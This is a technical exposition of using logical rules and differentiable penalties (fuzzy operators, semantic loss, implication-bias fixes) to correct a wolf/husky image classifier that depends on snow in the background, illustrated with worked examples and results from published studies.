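Suppose every training wolf stands on snow, every training husky stands on grass, all tails are visible, and the part detectors are always right. The table shows how a classifier that relies only on snow performs on four kinds of picture, only the first two of which occur in training.

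| Picture | In training? | Answer | wolf → muzzle | wolf → hanging tail | husky → curled tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | yes | wolf | holds | holds | holds |
| Husky on grass | yes | husky | holds | holds | holds |
| Husky on snow | no | wolf | holds | **violated** | holds |
| Wolf on grass | no | husky | holds | holds | **violated** |

The rule wolf → hanging tail holds on every training picture, so its penalty is zero. The classifier answers "wolf" on the pictures with snow, which are the pictures of wolves, and each of them shows a hanging tail. On the huskies the classifier answers "husky", so the rule's condition is false and the rule holds there too.

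The penalty is already zero and cannot fall lower, so no small change to the weights can reduce it. The rule therefore has no influence on training, and the classifier keeps relying on snow. Making the rule stronger doesn't help, because that only multiplies a penalty of zero by a larger number.

Every true rule that links labels to parts has this problem. Such a rule holds whenever the classifier gives the correct label and the part detectors are right, so on labelled pictures it only repeats what the labels already require. In the collection with 5% exceptions, the snow detector violates wolf → hanging tail on the 50 huskies on snow, but the label loss already penalises those answers. Adding the rule has much the same effect as giving those 50 pictures more weight.

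In real training, the network's values lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty is rarely exactly zero at the start. If the same network also learns to detect tails, some of its internal features will represent tails, and the class output may come to use them. But the rule doesn't require this, and snow remains the easier feature.

The rule contributes something new when the training pictures include unlabelled counterexamples. Suppose someone adds photographs of huskies on snow without labelling them. The tail detector finds a curled tail but the classifier predicts "wolf", which violates the rule, and the resulting penalty trains the classifier to lower its score for "wolf". Roychowdhury and colleagues use unlabelled pictures this way, reasoning that the rules should hold for every picture. The added pictures must include mismatches, because more wolves on snow would leave the penalty at zero.

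Counterexamples can also be synthetic. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses counterfactual explanations, which are pictures altered so that the classifier's answer changes, and feedback from a teacher. If adding snow to a picture of a husky changes the answer to "wolf", the teacher can point out that the animal is still a husky. According to the paper, the method outperformed alternatives on five datasets without prior knowledge of the misleading feature. The method doesn't need a logical rule because the teacher's feedback supplies the missing information.

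Each tail rule in the table detects only one of the two errors. A wolf on grass that the classifier calls a husky doesn't violate wolf → hanging tail, because the rule's condition is false. A list that contains only this rule can therefore only push the classifier away from "wolf".

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all training images of the digit 6 and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. Existing methods tended to satisfy the rule by making the network less likely to predict a 9 for any rotated image. This made the condition false everywhere. Takemura and Inoue (2026) point out in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* that the network therefore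 received no signal about what a 6 looks like. Li and colleagues' own method, which tracks how each example satisfies the rule, reached 98.8% accuracy.

For the wolf classifier, the simplest precaution is to write rules for both classes. The reverse rule, hanging_tail(x) → wolf(x), would also detect the wolf on grass, but it is true only if wolves and huskies are the only classes, since other animals such as foxes also have hanging tails.

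### Making the decision depend on the parts

The zero-penalty argument holds only if the classifier can classify an image without using the parts. If it can use only the parts, it labels an animal with a hanging tail "wolf" on any background. It then classifies all four pictures correctly, even if the training set contains no counterexamples. Concept bottleneck models apply this idea by first predicting a set of named concepts and then computing the class from them.

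Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the designer specify which concepts may influence which classes. A table of zeros and ones records the choice:

$$A_Y(i,j)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if concept } i \text{ may influence class } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The network removes every connection marked 0. A designer could allow hanging_tail to influence "wolf" and block snow from influencing either class.

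Ordinary concept bottlenecks can let through information other than the intended concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested this on pictures of clothing, using eight concepts that were too coarse to identify every garment. A classifier given the true value of every concept reached only 60% accuracy, but an ordinary bottleneck model reached 91.2%. The extra accuracy must have come from information that the concepts were not meant to carry. When the connections followed the designer's table, accuracy fell to about 57%.

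In the wolf case, a network might give muzzle(x) a value of 0.99 on snow and 0.90 on grass. Both values mean "yes", but the final layer could use the difference to infer the background. Restricting the connections makes this harder, but it doesn't help if the muzzle detector has learned to detect snow.

Kalampalikis and colleagues also offer an optional side channel, which carries information that the concepts miss. With it, accuracy on the clothing task rose to 92.4%. During training, they switch the side channel off at random so that the model relies more on the concepts. In a wolf classifier, however, such a channel could carry information about snow.

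### Irrelevance compares two pictures

No formula about a single picture can express an irrelevance rule such as "snow must not affect the decision". For the picture of a wolf on snow, a snow detector and a classifier that has learned anatomy both answer "wolf", and snow(x), muzzle(x) and hanging_tail(x) are true for both. Any formula built from these predicates therefore has the same truth value for both classifiers, although snow determines the answer of only one. If grass replaces the snow, the snow detector changes its answer to "husky", while the other classifier still answers "wolf".

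Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition. Let $X(z)$ be the picture as it would have been with background $z$ and everything else unchanged. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to the background if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all backgrounds } z \text{ and } z'.$$

Computer scientists who verify software call such requirements hyperproperties, because checking them involves comparing several runs of a program. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, give the example of a bank's model that decides on loans. Checking that the model denies a loan to a person with no income takes one run, but checking that a person who was denied a loan would still be denied it with a lower income takes two. *CertiFair* (2022) points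 out that checking fairness also requires comparing runs, and does this by joining two copies of a network into one that takes a pair of inputs.

The closest parallel to the snow rule is dependency fairness. As *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) defines it, two inputs that are equal except for a sensitive attribute must receive the same class. With the background in place of the sensitive attribute, this becomes

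$$\text{same\_except\_background}(x,x') \rightarrow \big(\text{wolf}(x)\leftrightarrow\text{wolf}(x')\big),$$

where ↔ means that the two sides have the same truth value. Irrelevance can therefore be a logical rule, as long as the rule covers pairs of pictures.

Ordinary collections don't contain such pairs, since nobody photographs the same wolf in the same pose and light on both snow and grass. For this reason, Veitch and colleagues consider it impossible to check counterfactual invariance directly from observed data. They derive a weaker condition that one can check. In their analysis, the right condition depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. A wolf looks as it does because it is a wolf, so the label comes first, and an invariant classifier must satisfy

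$$f(X)\perp Z \mid Y.$$

The classifier's output must be statistically independent of the background $Z$ among pictures with the same label $Y$. For example, its accuracy on wolves must be the same on snow and on grass.

The rule has to be restricted to pictures with the same label, because requiring equal rates of "wolf" predictions across all snow and grass pictures would penalise correct answers, as wolf(x) → not snow(x) does. In the collection of 2,000 pictures, wolves appear in 95% of the snow pictures and 5% of the grass pictures, so a perfect classifier predicts "wolf" at those rates.

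Even the right condition doesn't guarantee invariance, because a classifier could recognise 90% of wolves on each background and still change its answer on particular animals when the background changes. If the dataset contains no wolves on grass, nobody can calculate the comparison for wolves.

Another approach applies the rule to an explanation of the decision. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) describes feedback rules against focusing on an irrelevant feature across a whole set of pictures. It argues that such corrections need named concepts, which heat maps don't supply. Enforcing this kind of rule still requires some measure of what the decision depends on.

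### Exceptions and hidden parts

The tail rules have many exceptions. A wolf facing the camera may hide its tail, and a tired husky may lower its tail. Roychowdhury and colleagues' list for CIFAR-10, a similar benchmark with ten classes, includes the rule that birds fly, but ostriches don't. Such rules should therefore be soft, like the muzzle rule, which fails when a wolf walks away from the camera.

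Donadello and Serafini (2019) faced this problem in *Compensating Supervision Incompleteness with Prior Knowledge in Semantic Image Interpretation*, where they trained a system to recognise relationships between objects, such as "person rides horse". They wrote rules about what cannot happen, for example that clothes do not drive. In standard fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, a rule about all pictures is only as true as its worst case, so a single picture of a circus dog riding a horse would falsify "dogs do not ride".

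Donadello and Serafini used an average instead of the worst case. Suppose 97 of 100 wolves satisfy a rule completely and three, facing the wrong way, satisfy it to degree 0.05. The rule's truth value is 0.05 using the worst case, 0.97 using the arithmetic mean, and 0.64 using the harmonic mean, which they chose because it gives more weight to low values.

They also used the harmonic mean to combine the rules into one score. For types of relationship absent from training, the rules then raised the share of true relationships that appeared among the system's top 100 answers from 74.7% to 77.2%. When the score depended only on the least satisfied rule, adding the background rules made almost no difference (69.8% with them and 69.9% without). Apparently, a single rule that is hard to satisfy can keep the others from having an effect.

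Sometimes the rule can include the exception, as in wolf(x) and tail_visible(x) → hanging_tail(x). This version is true more often, but it requires another detector, and the network can then also make the condition false by giving tail_visible(x) a low value.

Some attributes are hard to see even in a clear picture. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) examines a program that identifies leaves by their margin, shape and texture. A trained network found the right species, but most people who looked at the same pictures disagreed with its values for margin and shape. People agreed with each other so little on texture that it probably could not be determined from the pictures. A rule for photographs should therefore name parts that people can recognise in them, even if a botanist may use texture with a leaf in hand.

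### Experts, ontologies and language models as sources of rules

People who knew the subject wrote most of the rules described so far. Writing rules takes time, and their wording affects the result. In its review of earlier methods, *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) lists sensitivity to how the rules are specified among the drawbacks of enforcing logical structure.

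Ontologies, which are databases of concepts and the relations between them, can save some of this work. WordNet supplies taxonomy rules, but these are of little use against the snow shortcut. Donadello and Serafini wrote their rules by hand and suggest that larger projects draw on FrameNet and VerbNet, which record what kinds of things can take part in an action. An ontology might include the fact that wolves have tails, but it is unlikely to include the fact that a particular photo collection has too many wolves on snow, so an irrelevance rule has to come from examining the classifier and its data.

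Language models can now turn descriptions into formal rules. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models of up to 117 billion parameters on 18 tasks. Each model had to write the constraint from a description of the task and a list of variables with their meanings. They then compared the combinations of true and false values allowed by the model's formula with those allowed by the correct one.

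For example, the variables wolf, muzzle and pointed ears have eight possible combinations of true and false, and the rule "wolf → muzzle and pointed ears" allows five of them.

| Formula | Combinations allowed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf → muzzle and pointed ears (correct) | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| wolf → muzzle | 6 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| wolf ↔ muzzle and pointed ears | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

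Precision is the share of the combinations a formula allows that are correct, recall is the share of correct combinations that it allows, and F1 combines the two. The two faulty formulas have similar scores, but the second formula in the table is too permissive and the third is too strict. The second allows a wolf without pointed ears. The third excludes everything that has a muzzle and pointed ears but is not a wolf, including most huskies. As a hard rule, it would make the correct answer impossible for those huskies.

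The best model in the main comparison, gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 of 0.79, with syntax errors in 7.8% of its formulas. The weakest, gemma3-27b, had an F1 of 0.04, with syntax errors in 56% of its formulas. More detailed task descriptions raised the average F1 across models from 0.33 to 0.46. Recall was generally higher than precision, so the faulty formulas tended to be too permissive.

Bortolotti and colleagues then trained networks with formulas from three of the models, using each model's best settings. The largest model produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, while one of the smaller models failed on six tasks and the other on seven. Most usable formulas were logically equivalent to the expert's. One permissive formula allowed 1.75 times as many combinations as it should have but lowered the network's F1 by at most 0.03. A strict formula that allowed only 2% of the correct combinations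 lowered it by 0.11. Small differences in these results are hard to interpret because on CIFAR-10, F1 fell by 0.06–0.07 even with formulas equivalent to the expert's.

The benchmark measures whether a model can formalise knowledge that someone has already described. A model could translate "wolves have muzzles" perfectly and still produce a rule that has no effect on the snow shortcut. Each constraint also applies only to the outputs for a single input, so the benchmark doesn't test irrelevance rules.

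If nobody supplies the variables, the language model has to choose them too. In *Concept-RuleNet*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that a system given only class names may choose things that no picture shows. It proposed "presence of allergic response" for basophils, a type of white blood cell. In their system, a vision-language model lists what is visible in a sample of training pictures, and a language model then combines these observations into rules. The system uses the rules to classify new pictures rather than as a training penalty.

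One vision-language model classified satellite photographs of land use with 41.3% accuracy by itself. Rules based only on class names raised this to 48.0%, and rules based on the pictures raised it to 57.3%. On blood cells, rules based only on class names lowered another model's accuracy from 11.6% to 10.1%, while rules based on the pictures raised it to 14.6%.

Concepts chosen from training pictures are more likely to be visible, but they can also bring the shortcut into the rules. If every training wolf stands on snow, "snow-covered ground" describes the class well, and a language model might well write snow(x) and pointed_ears(x) → wolf(x). Sinha and colleagues did not test their system on a dataset with a known background shortcut.

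Checking the rules against the training pictures would not expose the error. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a vision-language model proposes rules, a differentiable logic system tests them on a small set of labelled pictures, and the model revises them. The method recovered valid Sudoku constraints from pictures of puzzles, but those constraints hold in every valid puzzle. The rule snow(x) → wolf(x) holds only in the biased collection, so it would pass a test on every training picture. Rejecting it requires either a picture of a husky on snow or a person who knows that huskies are found there.

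## Turning rules into a training penalty

An unlabelled husky on snow can help to correct the snow shortcut only if training can measure how badly the classifier's answer breaks a rule. The measure has to change smoothly with the network's values, because training works by following slopes. It then enters the total loss next to the label loss:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+w\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}P_\theta(x_j)$$

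The first sum covers the $n$ labelled pictures. The second covers $m$ pictures with or without labels, and $P_\theta(x_j)$ is the penalty for breaking the rule on picture $x_j$. Choosing the weight $w$ is a separate problem.

The rule is wolf(x) → wolf_part(x), where wolf_part stands for a visible feature that separates wolves from huskies, such as a hanging tail. For a photograph of a husky on snow, the network gives wolf(x) the value 0.9 and wolf_part(x) the value 0.2. The husky is not a wolf and does not have the feature, so a good correction would lower the 0.9 and either leave the 0.2 unchanged or lower it too.

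### Fuzzy operators

Fuzzy logic extends "not", "and", "or" and "implies" to values between 0 and 1. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares many ways of doing this as training penalties. The table shows the three most common families, where $a$ is the value of A and $b$ is the value of B.

| | Product | Łukasiewicz | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
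| not A | $1-a$ | $1-a$ | $1-a$ |
| A and B | $ab$ | $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ | $\min(a,b)$ |
| A or B | $a+b-ab$ | $\min(1,\,a+b)$ | $\max(a,b)$ |
| A → B | $1-a+ab$ | $\min(1,\,1-a+b)$ | $\max(1-a,\,b)$ |
| Truth of the rule for the husky | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Every column matches ordinary logic when the values are exactly 0 or 1. The implications in the table come from rewriting A → B as "not A, or B". For the husky, the product version gives $1-0.9+0.9\times0.2=0.28$.

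Any function that falls to zero as the truth value rises to 1 can turn that value into a penalty. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm, which treats the rule like a label that should be "true". The husky's penalty is then $-\ln 0.28=1.27$ with the product operators, 1.20 with Łukasiewicz and 1.61 with Gödel.

Another construction, the residual implication, is fully true whenever $a\le b$. Otherwise, its Gödel version equals $b$ and its product version equals $b/a$, so the husky's rule has a truth of 0.20 under the first and 0.22 under the second. Residual implications are standard in mathematical fuzzy logic, but they are poor training signals.

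### Semantic loss

Another approach treats the network's values as probabilities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, imagined drawing each predicate's truth at random and independently, with the probability that the network gives it. The semantic loss of a rule $\alpha$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the draw satisfies the rule:

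$$L^s(\alpha,p)=-\ln\sum_{\mathbf{x}\,\models\,\alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,x_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i)$$

The sum runs over all combinations of true and false that satisfy $\alpha$, and $p_i$ is the network's value for predicate $i$. The husky has four combinations:

| wolf | wolf_part | Probability | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | yes |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | no |
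| false | true | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | yes |

The probabilities of the combinations that satisfy the rule add up to 0.28, so the semantic loss is 1.27, the same as the product penalty. The two agree because $1-a+ab$ is the probability of the rule when the predicates are independent. Łukasiewicz's 0.30 comes from adding the probability of "not wolf" (0.10) to that of "wolf_part" (0.20), which counts the combination in the third row twice.

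The product truth can differ from the value used in the semantic loss when a predicate occurs more than once. Suppose wolf has the value 0.9 and muzzle and hanging_tail each have 0.2. The rule "wolf → muzzle and hanging_tail" has a product truth of 0.136. The logically equivalent rule "(wolf → muzzle) and (wolf → hanging_tail)" has a product truth of $0.28^2 \approx 0.078$. The semantic loss uses 0.136 for both because it depends only on which combinations of true and false predicates satisfy the rule.

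This sensitivity to wording can make a fuzzy penalty useless. For comparison, Xu and colleagues tried two wordings of "exactly one class is true" with fuzzy operators. One always had a truth value of 1, and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything to learn from.

With semantic loss, the same rule had large effects when labels were scarce:

| Data | Labels | Without semantic loss | With semantic loss |
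|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100 | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 4,000 | 77.1% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 91.0% | 90.9% |

The last row fits the argument that a true rule adds little on labelled pictures. Once a network has fitted all the labels, it satisfies the rule and the semantic loss is almost zero. On unlabelled pictures, logic explains less of the gain than it seems to. On MNIST with 100 labels, Xu and colleagues reached 96.3% with an ordinary term that rewards confident answers without using a rule. The "exactly one class" rule rewards confidence in much the same way, so a snow detector that grew more confident would satisfy it perfectly.

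Semantic loss helps more when the rules describe a complicated output. For a network predicting the shortest path through a small grid, adding semantic loss raised the share of predictions that formed a valid path from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were entirely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. Accuracy on single edges fell from 85.9% to 83.1%.

### From "every picture" to an average

A rule about wolves applies to every picture, so training has to combine the rule's truth values for many pictures into one number. Strict fuzzy logic treats "for every x" as a long chain of "and". Gödel's "and" takes the minimum, so only the picture with the lowest truth value affects the weights at each step. Łukasiewicz's "and" over $m$ pictures is zero, with zero slope, unless their average truth value exceeds $(m-1)/m$. For a batch of 100 pictures, the average would have to exceed 0.99 before the rule could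 affect training.

The product version multiplies the truth values, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\ln\prod_{j=1}^{m}T_j=\sum_{j=1}^{m}-\ln T_j$$

Here $T_j$ is the rule's truth value on picture $j$. Dividing by $m$ gives the average penalty in the total loss, so with product operators and a logarithm, "for every picture" and "on average over the pictures" are equivalent. In practice, training evaluates the rule on one small batch at a time, and its truth value varies from batch to batch.

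*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes and extends a training framework of the same name, based on fuzzy logic. Donadello and Serafini used an earlier version of it for their relationship recogniser. The framework's language, Real Logic, connects symbols to numbers through a mapping called a grounding. A constant such as img_1 stands for the pixel values of one picture, and a variable x for a finite list of pictures. A predicate such as wolf stands for a function, usually a network, that takes a picture and returns a value between 0 and 1. Labels are also written as formulas, such as wolf(img_1) for a labelled wolf and "not wolf(img_2)" for a labelled husky. Training adjusts the networks' weights to make the whole list of formulas as true as possible. Assigning a network to the predicate hanging_tail does not ensure that the network detects tails.

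For "every", Logic Tensor Networks use an average with an adjustable exponent $p\ge1$:

$$1-\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(1-T_j)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $p$ grows it approaches the minimum. For the 100 wolves, three of which satisfy a rule only to degree 0.05, the result falls from 0.97 at $p=1$ to 0.84 at $p=2$ and 0.47 at $p=6$. A larger $p$ focuses training on the worst violations. These include huskies on snow, but also wolves whose tails are out of sight, so the choice of $p$ depends on how many genuine exceptions the rule has.

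The slopes of these operators can vanish or grow without limit when values reach exactly 0 or 1. Badreddine and colleagues prevent this by moving every value slightly away from the endpoint that causes the problem before applying the operator. They found this adjustment important in practice.

### Which of the two values changes

The network can reduce the husky's penalty by lowering wolf or by raising wolf_part. The slopes determine how much it does of each. With the product form, the penalty is $P=-\ln(1-a+ab)$, and its derivatives are

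$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}=\frac{1-b}{1-a+ab}=\frac{0.8}{0.28}=2.86,\qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial b}=-\frac{a}{1-a+ab}=-\frac{0.9}{0.28}=-3.21.$$

A network does not adjust $a$ and $b$ directly. It computes an unbounded number for each predicate, called a logit, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The slope of that function is $a(1-a)$, so values near 0 or 1 respond only weakly to a change in the logit. For the husky, the slopes are $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ for wolf and $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ for the part. Multiplying gives the push on each logit:

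$$\text{wolf: } 2.86\times0.09=0.26\ \text{downwards},\qquad \text{part: } 3.21\times0.16=0.51\ \text{upwards}$$

When the network classifies a husky as a wolf, the penalty pushes it twice as hard towards detecting a wolf part as towards dropping the label "wolf". Unless something else constrains the part detector, the network may learn to detect a part that is absent.

The ratio of the two pushes simplifies to

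$$\frac{\text{push to raise the part}}{\text{push to lower wolf}}=\frac{b}{1-a}.$$

The penalty mostly changes whichever value the network is less confident about. This is sensible if confident values are more likely to be right. With a shortcut, confidence is unreliable, because snow raises it for a bad reason. If the network gave wolf a value of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the ratio would rise from 2 to 20.

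If we repeat small steps on this one picture, with the two logits free to move and no other loss acting on them, the imbalance leaves wolf at 0.73 when the part reaches 0.90. The rule's truth is then 0.93 and the penalty has almost disappeared, but the classifier still predicts "wolf". In a real network the two values share most of their weights, so the exact path will differ.

If the picture is labelled "not a wolf", the usual two-class loss also lowers the wolf logit, with a gradient of 0.9, more than three times the rule's. Freezing the part detector helps too, because training can then reduce the penalty only by lowering the wolf logit. The rule is vulnerable when the husky is unlabelled and the detector is trainable.

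Choosing other fuzzy operators does not remove the problem. With the same logarithmic penalty, each of them pushes harder on the part:

| Implication | Truth | Push to lower wolf | Push to raise the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, $1-a+ab$ | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Łukasiewicz, $1-a+b$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Gödel, $\max(1-a,b)$ | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Product residual, $b/a$ | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

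Gödel's operator is the most erratic. It adjusts only the larger of $1-a$ and $b$, which here are 0.1 and 0.2, so it raises the part and leaves wolf alone. If the part's value were 0.09, it would lower wolf and leave the part alone. Łukasiewicz and the residual implications have zero slope whenever $a\le b$. As van Krieken and colleagues point out with a similar example about ravens, a network that gives wolf 0.499 and the part 0.5 still has something to learn, but under these operators the rule is already fully satisfied.

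They tested the operators on MNIST with 1% of the digits labelled. The network also learned a predicate same(x, y) under rules such as "if x is a zero and y is a zero, they are the same". Without the rules, it recognised 95.2% of the test digits.

| Operators | "Not A, or B" implication | Residual implication |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 96.5% | 94.8% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Gödel | 95.3% | 95.0% |

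Only the ordinary product form was clearly better than training without rules. The comparison is not quite even, because the product runs used a rule weight of 10 and the others used a weight of 1. Still, the result is consistent with the analysis of the slopes, and Logic Tensor Networks also use the product form.

### Empty satisfaction

A classifier that never predicts "wolf" satisfies wolf(x) → wolf_part(x) on every picture. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and the fuzzy penalties can push the classifier towards it during training.

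The reason is that most pictures have nothing to do with a given rule. Consider a husky on grass that the network already classifies correctly, with a value of 0.05 for both wolf and the part. The rule's truth is 0.95, so the penalty is small, but it still pushes the wolf logit down by 0.047. The push to raise the part is 0.0025, one nineteenth as much. In the made-up collection with 950 huskies on grass and 50 on snow, suppose that all huskies on grass have these values and all huskies on snow have 0.9 for wolf and 0.2 for the part. The pictures on grass then supply 78% of the total push to lower wolf, even though the network already classifies them correctly. Because all pictures share the network's weights, this pressure can also lower the wolf value for real wolves.

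*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) calls this tendency implication bias. A penalty has this bias if lowering the "if" side still increases the rule's truth when that side is already close to zero. The ordinary product, Łukasiewicz and Gödel implications are all biased by this definition.

The effect appeared in an experiment with coloured shapes in four clusters. Blue shapes were always circles, green shapes were always squares, and so on. The network had labels for the shapes only, plus one rule, either "blue → circle" or "circle → blue". Before training with the rule, it predicted the colours correctly. Afterwards, it never predicted blue. In one run it also misclassified shapes, despite having labels for them, because predicting a circle risked a penalty.

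The experiment in which Li and colleagues replaced the labels for the digit 6 with a rule about upside-down 9s gives a measure of how complete the evasion can be. They recorded how often the network satisfied the rule on images of 6, and by which side:

| Method | Accuracy | Rule satisfied | "If" side false | "Then" side true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| DL2 (a penalty built from sums and products) | 89.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
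| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

The network trained with semantic loss satisfied the rule almost everywhere but never recognised a 6. Semantic loss also lowered accuracy, so a high rate of satisfied rules is poor evidence that a network has learned what the rules mean.

Whether a false "if" side is a mistake depends on the picture, though. It is a mistake for the digit 6, because the upside-down image does look like a 9. For the husky on snow, the right correction is to give up "wolf" rather than raise the score for the part. A remedy that always favours the "then" side would help with the digits but make the husky prediction worse.

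Van Krieken and colleagues' measurements were similarly mixed. With the product operators, only 8% of the slope in their experiment raised "then" sides. Of that share, 72% went to statements that were true, compared with about 10% for random guessing. The slope that lowered "if" sides was right 99% of the time, but guessing could do about as well because most "if" sides were false.

### Recording how a picture satisfies the rule

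Li and colleagues attach extra variables to each rule that record how a given picture should satisfy it. For "not A, or B", the penalty is a weighted mixture of two costs:

$$S=\min_{0\le\tau\le1}\;\tau\,S_{\text{not }A}+(1-\tau)\,S_B$$

$S_{\text{not }A}$ measures how far A is from being false, and $S_B$ measures how far B is from being true. Training adjusts $\tau$, which can differ between pictures, together with the network's weights. If $\tau$ moves towards 0 for a picture, the penalty concentrates on making B true for that picture. For a list of rules joined by "and", a second set of variables is adjusted to increase the penalty, giving more weight to the rules that are furthest from being true.

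The mixture also ensures that a formula's penalty is never lower than that of any formula it logically implies, so a falling penalty means that the network is getting closer to satisfying the rule. Li and colleagues derive the balance between rule loss and label loss from a statistical model instead of leaving the user to choose $w$.

On the digits, the variables settled on the intended side for the 6s. The network also reached 80.2% accuracy on USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits, compared with 82.1% for a network trained with all labels. Accuracy with semantic loss fell to 48.7% on USPS. A test on CIFAR-100 used 10,000 labelled and 30,000 unlabelled photographs. The rule was that a network should predict the broad category, such as "people", with high confidence, even when its confidence in the class within that category is low. The method raised the share of pictures satisfying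 this rule from 48.5% to 87.2% with one network and from 63.0% to 81.1% with another, and it also improved accuracy. DL2 lowered the share to 31.2% with the second network.

None of these tests contained a misleading background, and the formula offers no specific protection against one. For the husky, let $S_{\text{not wolf}}$ be the distance of the wolf score from 0, which is 0.9, and $S_{\text{part}}$ the distance of the part score from 1, which is 0.8. The minimum favours the smaller distance, so on this picture alone $\tau$ would shift towards raising the part score. The method worked on the digits because the labelled 9s had taught the network to recognise the "if" side reliably, whereas in the wolf case the "if" side is the classifier's own biased answer.

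### Giving less weight to irrelevant pictures

The reduced implication-bias logic loss, proposed by He and colleagues, is a simpler change. It keeps the rule's translation but changes how the penalties are averaged over pictures. One version ignores every picture whose penalty is below a threshold. Another squares the penalties, which multiplies each picture's slope by twice its penalty, reducing the influence of pictures that almost satisfy the rule.

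In the collection of 1,000 huskies, squaring multiplies the push from each husky on snow by 2.5 and the push from each husky on grass by 0.1. This raises the share of the total push to lower the wolf score that comes from the 50 pictures of huskies on snow from 22% to 88%, which is the right direction for correcting a shortcut.

The gains in He and colleagues' own experiments depended heavily on the rules. One task arranged CIFAR-10 photographs into addition equations in which each of the ten classes stood for a digit, so recognising three pictures largely determined the fourth. The other task used CIFAR-100 with rules such as "shark → fish".

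| Penalty | Equations, one label per class | CIFAR-100, ten labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product | 19.0% | 44.5% |
| Semantic loss | 67.9% | 43.1% |
| Reduced-bias loss with threshold | 85.8% | 45.6% |

In the equation task, the ordinary and reduced-bias penalties used the same rule weight, so the ordinary penalty might have collapsed less with a smaller weight. On CIFAR-100, the new loss gained 0.4 points over a network trained without any rules, which reached 45.2%. He et al. attribute the difference to the strength of the knowledge, since the rule "shark → fish" does not indicate which fish a misclassified picture shows. Rules that link wolves to their parts are closer to this weaker kind of knowledge.

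Van Krieken and colleagues had earlier reshaped the implication by passing the rule's truth value through an S-shaped curve. The curve is almost flat near 0 and 1, so the slope is small for pictures that nearly satisfy the rule. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) reports that this sigmoidal version of the product implication balanced the corrections to the two sides of the rule and performed better than the other implications. According to He and colleagues, it still counts as biased under their definition.

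Squaring, thresholds and S-shaped curves depend only on the rule's truth value for a picture. They can change how much one picture matters relative to another, but within a picture they multiply both pushes by the same factor. For the husky on snow, the push to raise the part therefore stays twice as large as the push to lower wolf.

Logic Tensor Networks can remove the "if" side of a rule with a guarded quantifier, which restricts the rule to pictures that meet a yes-or-no condition. The other pictures have no effect on training. Suppose one of three pictures fails the condition and the statement has truth values of 0.7 and 0.8 on the other two. The guarded rule then has an average truth of 0.75. If the rule were written as an implication, it would be fully true for the picture that fails the condition, and the average would be 0.83.

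The rule "every picture with the label wolf shows a wolf part" can train the part detector without putting any pressure on the class, but it leaves out the husky on snow. "Every picture that the classifier calls a wolf shows a wolf part" would include the husky, but training could satisfy the rule there only by raising the wolf-part score, because the condition has no gradient. For shortcuts, an ordinary implication with a protected part detector is therefore safer than using the classifier's answer to select pictures.

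### The cost of semantic loss

Semantic loss adds up the probabilities of all combinations of true and false predicates that satisfy a rule. With $n$ predicates there are $2^n$ possible combinations, so 30 predicates have more than a billion. Computer scientists call this calculation weighted model counting, and it has no known efficient solution for arbitrary formulas.

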